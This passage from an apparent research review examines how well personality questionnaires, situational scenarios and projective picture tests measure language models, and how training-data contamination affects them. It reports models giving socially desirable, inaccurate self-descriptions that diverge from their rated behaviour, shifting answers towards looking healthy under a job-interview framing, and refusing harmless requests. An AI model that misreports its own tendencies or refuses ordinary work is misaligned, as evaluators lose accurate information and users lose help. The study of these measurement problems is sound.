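| Answers changed with instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Answers changed with paraphrase | 22.9% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16.8% |

TRAIT does better on nearly every row, and the drop in refusals alone makes comparisons between models much fairer. The exception is paraphrasing, which changed answers to Big Five items about as often in TRAIT as in the original inventory. None of these checks tests directly for contamination, since a test can be stable and easy to steer even when the model can identify exactly what it measures.

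Two psychology professionals judged whether options from 200 items indicated a high or a low level of the trait. They were right 97.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues rightly present this as confirmation that the options are well made, but it also suggests that a capable model can tell which level each option indicates.

Another of their experiments tested GPT-4 on statements from a public 300-item inventory in Goldberg's pool. It correctly named the trait behind 49.7% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. When given the trait, it correctly identified whether a statement indicated a high or low level 97.7% of the time. The inventory's scoring key is on the web, so a model that had memorized it should have named far more of the traits. But to give the attractive answer, a model mainly needs to recognize whether a statement indicates a high or low level of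 a trait.

Models also often give inconsistent answers to the five scenarios written from one description. For agreeableness and extraversion, their answers split three to two between high and low, in either direction, on more than half of the descriptions (51.9% and 53.1%). Five coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this to people, who also behave differently in different situations. A model's single answer to "I'm outgoing and sociable" therefore hides much of this variation, and its answer to any one scenario is weak evidence about the trait.

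### Six responses, one for each trait

A situational judgment test gives the respondent a realistic problem from a job and several possible responses to choose from. Organizations use such tests to select staff and to admit people to professional training. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built one for models that play police officers, partly because Han and colleagues had found evidence that models know the traditional inventories.

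Specialists in personality and workplace psychology wrote 20 scenarios that a police officer might face, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait. GPT-4.1 then produced many variants by changing features such as the urgency, the threat level, the time of day and the people involved. Because all six responses are meant to be acceptable, a model can't score well just by avoiding the bad ones, as it could in TRAIT. The format is somewhat like the matched pairs that Okada and colleagues used to counter flattering answers.

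The experts noticed that some responses suited more than one trait, a problem the researchers call trait bleed. A response that could come from either an agreeable officer or an honest one has no clear score. So a language model rated how well each response fitted its trait, from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 rewrote those that scored below 5. A psychologist and a patrol officer later rated 30 of the finished tests, and the average fit was between 4.87 and 5.00 for every trait. They rated the realism of the scenarios lower, at 3.83, while GPT-4o mini rated it 5.00.

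This rewriting makes the trait easier to see, whereas Song and colleagues tried to make it harder to see with their cue-reduced items. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict even when the scenarios are new. A researcher can score a response only if it points clearly to one trait, and the more clearly it does, the easier it is for the model to work out what the test is about.

Yost and colleagues found that trait scores from the scenarios correlated at 0.25 to 0.35 with scores from the HEXACO questionnaire. They also compared both sets of scores with results on existing benchmarks. Agreeableness scores from the scenarios correlated at 0.70 with performance on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, while those from the questionnaire correlated at 0.51. They conclude that scenario tests are a better guide to behaviour than self-report.

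That may be right, but the evidence is narrow. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, playing different officers. The benchmarks also have the model choose among answers to a described situation, so part of the closer match may come from the shared format. The officer being played accounted for only 3.8% of the variation in choices, compared with 38.9% for the scenario, and the analysis couldn't attribute the rest to either. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, so random output doesn't explain the officer's small share.

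### Do the old traits suit models?

TRAIT and the police scenarios use new text to measure traits that psychologists found in people. If those traits don't describe models, better items won't help. Zierahn and colleagues adapted inventories for models, and these covered the Big Five adequately where the human originals did not. They used the best of their candidate inventories to test whether the human traits describe models. Their sample of 244 models from 49 families was far broader than most in this research.

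Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores. If the other 97% were independent noise from one answer to the next, the formula for Cronbach's alpha would give a ten-item scale a reliability of only 0.24, and a scale would need about 75 items to reach the usual threshold of 0.70. The noise probably isn't independent, so the real figures could be quite different, but a short Big Five scale is clearly a poor way to tell these models apart.

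Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. Adapting the items therefore did not remove the bias towards these traits that Salecha and colleagues had found with published items. Questionnaire answers can't show whether tuning changed how the models behave or only how they describe themselves.

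### Traits on which models differ

Contreras (2026) replaced the traits as well as the items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He started with 12 tendencies that researchers had seen vary between models, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested detail and apologizing a lot. For each, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four options each.

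The statements describe visible habits instead of feelings. For example, a forward-keyed statement about response length is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras also avoided words such as "always", because every model gives the same answer to statements that contain them. Contreras avoided wording that would require a model to admit a fault, too. Models uniformly disagree that they do something "unnecessarily", so the items about refusals refer to requests "that others might consider acceptable".

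Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times in March 2026, each time in a fresh conversation. The items had just been written for the study, so almost certainly none of these models had trained on them.

Contreras grouped the statements using factor analysis, which looks for sets of items whose scores rise and fall together from model to model, rather than deciding the groups in advance. The analysis produced five factors and kept 100 of the 240 statements. The factors are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and willingness to give opinions), and verbosity (including disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

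The instrument is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha is at least 0.93 for every factor. The same five factors appeared in both halves of the data, and 90% to 100% of the items stayed on their factor when Contreras left out any one developer. The correlations between the models' scores in the two halves were all at least 0.965. Models differed considerably on most factors. Responsiveness, for example, ranged from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because its traits were chosen to be ones on which models differ, the instrument could separate models in a way that the Big Five inventory of Zierahn and colleagues could not.

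Deference was an exception. No model scored above 1.98 out of 5, so the models differed only in how firmly they rejected the description. Calling oneself deferential means admitting to being a pushover, and models seem to avoid that whether or not they have seen the item before. The items avoided self-deprecating wording, but the models still rejected them.

### Self-description against rated behaviour

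To test whether the scores reflected the models' behavior, Contreras used 20 casual user requests, four for each factor. Each request gave a model room to show the tendency without requiring it. One asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that invites strong opinions. Each model replied five times to each request, for a total of 2,500 replies.

Three of the models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges. Each scored every reply on the five factors, except those from its own company's models. Contreras recruited 151 human raters online from English-speaking countries. They rated 300 of the replies, selected to cover every model and request, and gave 906 ratings in total, a median of 37 per model.

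The table shows how strongly the different measures agreed about which models were high or low on each factor.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
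| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and model judges largely agreed on how the models differed (an average correlation of 0.51), but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings (0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18). Selecting replies across the full range of the judges' scores may have raised the 0.51 somewhat. Even so, the human ratings contain information that is missing from the questionnaire scores.

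Guardedness is the most informative factor because the human ratings were most reliable for it. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score was slightly less guarded than the average model's, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score was 1.98 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship. With a reliability of 0.31, the highest correlation with verbosity we could expect to observe is about 0.55. The observed 0.40 is substantial relative to that limit, and correcting for unreliability raises it to 0.71. The same correction leaves the correlations for the other four factors between −0.18 and 0.26. The verbosity result is still uncertain, because with only 25 models the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation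 of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

On responsiveness, the questionnaire scores matched model judges' ratings much better than people's (0.53 against 0.18). The difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but the test was not corrected for the other comparisons, so it could be chance. If the difference is real, the common shortcut of checking a questionnaire against a language model's ratings of replies could make the questionnaire look valid when people's ratings would disagree with it. Models trained on similar text and feedback may share a concept of what a responsive assistant is like.

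Contreras thinks the gap arises because later training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behavior match. He also acknowledges that the requests may not have brought out the tendencies. A question about restaurants, for instance, gives a model little to refuse. When he compared each factor only with the four requests designed for it, the average correlation was still 0.01, but those subsets were too small to be reliable.

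The format could be at fault too. The 60 scenario items covered the same 12 tendencies as the statements, yet the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). This matters for TRAIT and the police scenarios, because moving from statements to scenarios can change which model looks bold or cautious. Contreras compared only the statements with human ratings, so nobody knows whether the scenarios would have matched those ratings better.

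The models could not have memorized these items, and there were no published average scores or interpretations for them to imitate, but their self-reports still failed. It is therefore fairly clear that contamination isn't the only problem with questionnaire scores, and a researcher who removes it shouldn't expect the scores to become valid. The study can't show how much contamination adds to the problem for older inventories, and Contreras doesn't claim that his items predict behaviour better than those written for people. The models had also been trained on plenty of text about AI assistants in general, including complaints that they hedge, flatter and refuse too much, so they had a standard description of an assistant even without a published questionnaire.

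### Questions about one behaviour

New items predict behaviour better when they concern one particular action. Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no link between the Big Five and behaviour. In the same experiments, they also used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's actions follow from their intentions. Those intentions depend on people's attitude to the action, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. The items name the situation. For example, one item for a card game that measures risk-taking reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

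When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at an average of 0.40 across three tasks, about as strongly as in people. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at only 0.06 to 0.07. On a fourth task, which measures implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes used them more.

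A model that can see its own answers may act in line with them, much as GPT-4 may have matched its later ratings to its earlier ones. So Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with the questions in one conversation and the task in another. The link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias and, partly, for honesty. The models' behaviour on those two tasks was also more stable from one conversation to another.

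These correlations also measure something different from Contreras's. Kocielnik and colleagues tested, one model at a time, whether it behaved differently under settings in which it gave different answers, while Contreras compared models with one another. A model's stated intention might predict its next move in a card game even if ranking models by stated intention were useless. Anyone choosing between models needs a reliable ranking, and the evidence that stated intentions provide one is poor.

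### Keeping the items new

The items in TRAIT, the police scenarios and the 100-item instrument are all public. Other scientists can therefore check and reuse them, as Goldberg wanted, but developers may also include them in future training data. When Popa and colleagues used TRAIT in 2026, some of the models they tested could already have been trained on it.

Private items are less likely to end up in training data, but they are hard to criticize. Outsiders who could see only the scores would find it much harder to notice Lee and colleagues' odd result with paraphrases, or an unconvincing police scenario. Privacy is also incomplete when a model runs only on a company's servers, because a researcher has to send it the items and trust the company not to train on them. Testing a downloaded model avoids this risk.

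Researchers could publish half of a new item set and keep the other half back, which would turn the release into an experiment. Let *A* be the average score on the published half and *B* the average on the private half, each for models trained before and after the release. The effect of publication is

$$E = (A_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{after}}) - (A_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose earlier models average 4.0 on the half that later becomes public and 3.9 on the private half, while later models average 4.4 and 4.1. Both averages rise, perhaps because of changes in training, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.3. The extra 0.2 is a fair estimate of the effect of exposure. This works better than comparing an old inventory with new items, because both halves start out equally unfamiliar to the models.

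The alternative is to replace the items regularly, as examination boards do. A new set is never exactly as easy to agree with as the old one, so researchers have to adjust scores to make them comparable. They could give both sets to the same group of downloaded models, whose parameters are fixed, so they can't learn the old items later. If the group averages 3.6 on last year's set and 3.3 on this year's, a new model that scores 3.5 this year would have scored about 3.8 on last year's set. This adjustment assumes that the two sets differ by the same amount for every model, which is doubtful when answers depend so much on wording and format.

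Researchers who replace the items also lose the human norms that made the old inventories attractive. The Big Five Inventory has decades of scores from people, so a researcher can say that a model's conscientiousness is higher than that of most students. Contreras's scores show only whether a model is higher or lower than the other 24 models, and adding a few very cautious models would make the rest look bolder about refusals even though they hadn't changed. It isn't clear how much has been lost, since a trait may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, but the norms did provide a check on the items themselves.

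For new items about human traits, researchers can restore that check by having volunteers answer them alongside an established inventory. Lee and colleagues had people sort the options but did not report whether extraverted people choose the extraverted ones. Value Portrait took its labels from people's own scores. Volunteers have no comparable habits to report for items about refusing requests or adding disclaimers, so they can help only by judging what models do. Contreras shows that this is possible, but agreement on individual replies was modest, at 0.43 for guardedness and 0.18 for responsiveness, where 1 would be perfect. The comparison was usable only after averaging many ratings for each model.

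## Picture tests whose pictures the model has seen

Contreras's items were new to the models, but they were still sentences, and a model could tell which habit each one described. A picture has no wording to remember or interpret. In a projective test, the respondent interprets something ambiguous, and a rater looks for signs of personality in the response. The best-known test of this kind besides the Rorschach inkblots is the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan developed at Harvard in the 1930s. It has 31 cards. One is blank, and most of the others show people in unclear situations. The respondent tells a story about each card, including what led up to the scene, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends.

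Murray reasoned that storytellers lower their guard because they don't realize how much they are revealing. Researchers who study motivation use picture stories for a similar reason. According to the review *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, people are not readily aware of some of their lasting preferences, so asking about them doesn't work.

Once models could read images, picture tests looked like a way to avoid the problems with questionnaires. A picture has no statement to match to a trait and no answer scale with one end more desirable than the other. The scoring is also hard to guess. *Attachment Style and Internet Addiction*, a study that used the Rorschach, calls the test "immune" to bias because respondents can't see how the examiner codes their answers, which assumes they haven't read the manual. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, gave 30 TAT pictures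 to GPT-4o and the open model QvQ 72B, partly because they believed the pictures were hard to find online.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether these tests work on people. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) found support for the validity of only a few Rorschach and TAT scores. Woike and McAdams replied in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity* that the review was slanted. Reliability is disputed too. Picture-story tests usually have poor internal consistency. *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT* (Gruber and Kreuzpointner, 2013) attributes this to treating each picture as an item, and reports higher values when each scoring category is treated as an item instead.

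Even a higher Cronbach's alpha would not make the scores useful. In a 1975 experiment, clinicians using only TAT stories correctly distinguished patients from non-patients 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 88% of the time with the MMPI alone and 80% with both tests.

### What Gemini said about card 12F

In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made new pictures for testing models. They first used questions at three levels to check whether models already knew the old pictures.

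| Level | Example of a question | What counts as strong evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the test | What card number is this? | The model names the card or mentions Henry Murray |
| Standard interpretation | Tell a complete story based on this picture | The story closely matches the card's classic interpretation |
| Background facts | When was this image made, and which trait does it assess? | The model gives facts that the picture doesn't show |

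Wang and colleagues say they questioned several models, but they report only the answers Google's Gemini gave about one card. Gemini identified it as card 12F of the TAT, in which an older, hooded woman stands behind a younger one. It explained what the test is for and listed common interpretations, such as conflict between generations, or the older woman as the younger one's future self. The researchers counted this as strong evidence at all three levels and concluded that the training data of current multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) most likely includes the classic pictures.

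That is a large conclusion to draw from one card, and Gemini probably had information from outside its training data. Its reply names GenPT as a framework for assessing language models, and it is unlikely to have learned the name of a project still in development from its training data. The name probably came from an earlier conversation, stored memory or a web search. The same source could have identified the picture as a TAT card, and perhaps which card it was. Gemini may well have learned about the card in training, since the TAT has been in use for about 90 years, but this reply is poor evidence of that.

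Even in a clean session, a model's story about a card would be weak evidence that it had seen the card before. An interpretation becomes standard because many people come up with it when they first see the card, and an old woman behind a young one would make most people think of ageing. Correctly naming the card's number would be much better evidence, because nobody could work that out from the picture. Even then, the model might be matching the picture to a written description of the card without having seen the image before.

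The same doubt applies to inkblot tests. Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, showed all ten Rorschach cards once each to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0. Only GPT-4o revealed that it knew the test, but the researchers didn't ask the other two. They acknowledge that the models may have encountered the cards and scoring concepts in training, and they recommend using new inkblots.

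### Making and scoring new pictures

Wang and colleagues made their pictures with the image generators FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion. The prompts asked for soft, nearly colourless scenes with indistinct faces, such as two figures in a dim, featureless room, one of them turned slightly away. Psychologists and art experts then checked the results for offensive content, originality and the potential to inspire a story. The final set has 28 scenes, 13 inkblots and 97 unfinished sentences.

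The inkblots are less new than the scenes. The researchers made at least one for each of the ten Rorschach cards, following the original's design and asking for a similar style. In one prompt, they asked for contours that suggest a bat or moth, a common answer to two of the original cards. A model that has read about the usual answers could reuse them here.

The respondents were models playing 15 anime characters, whose personalities the researchers wanted to recover, and 15 counselling clients with known levels of depression and suicide risk. Each responded to eight scenes, ten inkblots and 20 unfinished sentences. A second model scored the responses. It rated each story about a scene from 1 to 7 on the eight dimensions of SCORS-G, a scale psychologists use for TAT stories. The dimensions include the complexity of the story's characters, the emotional tone and the handling of aggression.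 The researchers averaged the ratings over the eight scenes.

For the inkblots, the scoring model counted features of the answers, and fixed formulas turned the counts into scores. The score for relationships is

$$3M + 2\,COP + H - \left[2(AGC + AGM) + 2\,MOR + 3M^-\right]$$

Here *M* counts human movement, *COP* counts cooperation and *H* counts whole human figures. *AGC* counts threatening objects, *AGM* counts aggressive actions, *MOR* counts damage or decay, and *M*⁻ counts human movement that doesn't fit the shape of the blot. "Two people dancing" earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, and "a crushed insect" loses 2. In the last step, the scoring model used all the scores and its explanations of them to assign a level of each trait or risk.

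The researchers repeated the scoring of the same responses with three small models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini). They also had experts annotate the responses, but don't report how closely the models' scores agreed with the experts'.

### A test that gives a different answer each time

To measure reliability, Wang and colleagues compared results under a neutral prompt with results under two others. One described a job interview and asked the respondent to show its best self, and the other described confidential counselling and asked for honest answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), on which 0 is again the level expected by chance. They also calculated how one-sided the changes were:

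$$DCR = \frac{\max(n_\uparrow, n_\downarrow)}{n_\uparrow + n_\downarrow}$$

where $n_\uparrow$ and $n_\downarrow$ are the numbers of ratings that rose and fell. A value of 1 means that every change went the same way. The table gives the ranges across both prompts and, for the projective tests, across the three scoring models.

| What the test measured | κ, questionnaire | κ, projective tests | DCR, questionnaire | DCR, projective tests |
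|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.23 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Myers-Briggs type | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Depression | 0.76 to 0.77 | −0.20 to −0.07 | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Suicide risk | 0.67 to 0.79 | −0.42 to 0.05 | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.78 |

The researchers emphasize the suicide questionnaire, where 71% of the changes in the job interview and 88% of those in counselling were towards healthier answers. The projective tests showed no such consistent shift, and the researchers conclude that these tests are resistant to bias towards desirable answers.

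A random number generator would pass that check too, since its changes would have no consistent direction and its κ would be about 0. The projective ratings of depression and suicide risk look much like random numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute the low κ to the small sample of 15 clients, each rated once. A small sample makes κ erratic, but if the true agreement were good, some of the 12 values should have been high. Ten are negative, and the highest is 0.05.

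The projective results also show one strong lean. When Intern-S1-mini did the scoring, 82% of the changes in depression ratings in the job interview were towards better health, which with 15 clients must mean nine changes out of 11. The researchers don't count this as faking good because they also require a high κ, so an unreliable test never counts as faked. But nine out of 11 could be chance, since 11 coin tosses would give an average DCR of 0.62.

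The design also has no second run under the neutral prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the interview or the counselling room and how much came from telling a new story.

The final ratings were not very accurate either. On the Big Five, the questionnaire gave the right level 37% of the time and the projective tests 24% to 33%, compared with 20% for guessing among five levels. The projective tests did better on depression, rating three to six of the 15 clients correctly, while the questionnaire rated two correctly. For suicide risk, the questionnaire was right for three clients, and the projective tests were right for six, four or one, depending on which model did the scoring. Guessing among four levels would be right for about four clients.

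In another check, the simulated clients had a supportive counselling conversation before the test. When Qwen3-8B scored the test, the average depression rating changed by 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.08 on the questionnaire. With the other two scoring models, it changed by 0.07 and 0.00. Wang and colleagues accept that this sensitivity depends on the scoring model.

Contamination may also have come back in through the characters. The personality labels for the anime characters come from a public website, the Personality Database, so a model may have read which Myers-Briggs type a character is supposed to have. That would help it more on a questionnaire about types than in a story about two strangers.

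### Fifteen models and the original cards

Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues published *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* in February 2026, a few months before GenPT appeared. They gave seven original TAT cards to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model answered as itself and wrote nine stories per card, three for each of three versions of the instructions, with a new conversation for each story. Four models then rated all 945 stories on SCORS-G.

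The stories scored high. They averaged between 6.23 and 6.36 out of 7 for understanding the causes of people's behaviour, complexity of characters and coherence of identity. The lowest averages, 4.92 to 5.54, were for handling of aggression, self-esteem and moral investment. GPT-5 had the highest overall score (6.7) and Llama 3.2 90B the lowest (5.1). Dzega and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models consistently do better, but their figures include exceptions. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 5.8, slightly below the older, smaller GPT-4o mini at 5.9.

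The researchers didn't check whether the models recognized the cards. Scores were lowest on card 3BM, which shows a figure huddled on the floor near a gun, and card 14, which shows a silhouette against a bright window. People also tell darker stories about these two cards. Models may respond to pictures much as people do, or they may have read what people usually say about these cards. A gun on the floor would also darken almost anyone's story, whether or not they had been exposed to the test.

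If the models did know the cards, their high scores would be hard to interpret as personality. Psychologists have published a great deal about what a mature TAT story contains, and a model that recognizes the task can write one. Even if a model doesn't recognize it, its SCORS-G scores partly reflect good writing, because rounded characters and clear causes earn points. Two of the three highest-scoring dimensions, complexity and the understanding of causes, are the ones that correlate with intelligence test scores in people. The scores can still be used to compare how well the 15 models write psychologically rich stories for these seven pictures.

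Dzega and colleagues suggest that models score low on aggression because they avoid hostile content to look good or because they portray it poorly, and say their design can't separate the two. The scoring could also explain the low score. In GenPT's version of the scale, a story with no evidence on a dimension gets a 4. If the four rating models did something similar, peaceful stories would lower the average for aggression even if the models writing them had no difficulty with it.

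The models that rated the stories may also have seen test material before. Dzega and colleagues chose them from a larger group because they agreed best with one another, and compared their ratings with human experts' ratings of 90 example stories. The models' ratings differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average, and their rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.60 to 0.68. But the stories and their expert ratings come from the scale's scoring guide, and a training manual for the scale has been on a university website, so the models could have seen such examples.

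All four raters were also among the 15 storytellers, and GPT-5's ratings of its own stories counted toward their top score. Self-preference doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a rater and its stories averaged only 5.6.

Different raters can draw very different conclusions from the same answers. Csigó and Cserey asked Claude 3.7 to interpret the three models' inkblot answers, and it described them as harmonious and well regulated. The researchers, reading the answers as if a patient had given them, noticed the masks, disguises and sacred figures, and saw signs of suspicion and narcissistic fantasy. They don't believe either description applies to a language model.

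### How to test the new pictures

Wang and colleagues asked Gemini about an old card but report no such questions about the new ones. A clean test would ask many models the same questions about both sets, in fresh sessions without memory, web search or revealing file names. It would also need pictures that belong to no test. Murray and Morgan took many of their test pictures from illustrated magazines, so other pictures from those magazines would be a good choice.

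Suppose a model attributes 90% of the original cards to the TAT, 60% of the new scenes and 10% of the magazine pictures. The 30-point gap between the cards and the new scenes comes from familiarity with particular images. The 50-point gap between the new scenes and the magazine pictures comes from the style of the scenes, whose soft greys and unclear faces look like a psychological test. The new scenes would then keep the model from relying on its memory of the pictures, but it would still recognize the test in most of them. That recognition matters because GPT-4's answers shifted when Salecha and colleagues merely named the survey.

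The next step would be to test whether familiarity changes the scores by having the same models and a group of volunteers tell stories about both sets of pictures. As with reworded items, familiarity could explain only the part of the models' drop in scores that the volunteers don't share. The raters should not know who told a story or which set its picture came from. Each model should also take the test twice under the same neutral prompt.

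The pictures would have to stay private until then. Wang and colleagues have posted theirs online with a request not to train on them, but a company collecting web pages in bulk may never notice it. The scores would still need to be compared with behaviour. If the low scores for aggression mean anything, the models that handle it worst in their stories should also handle hostile users worse than other models.
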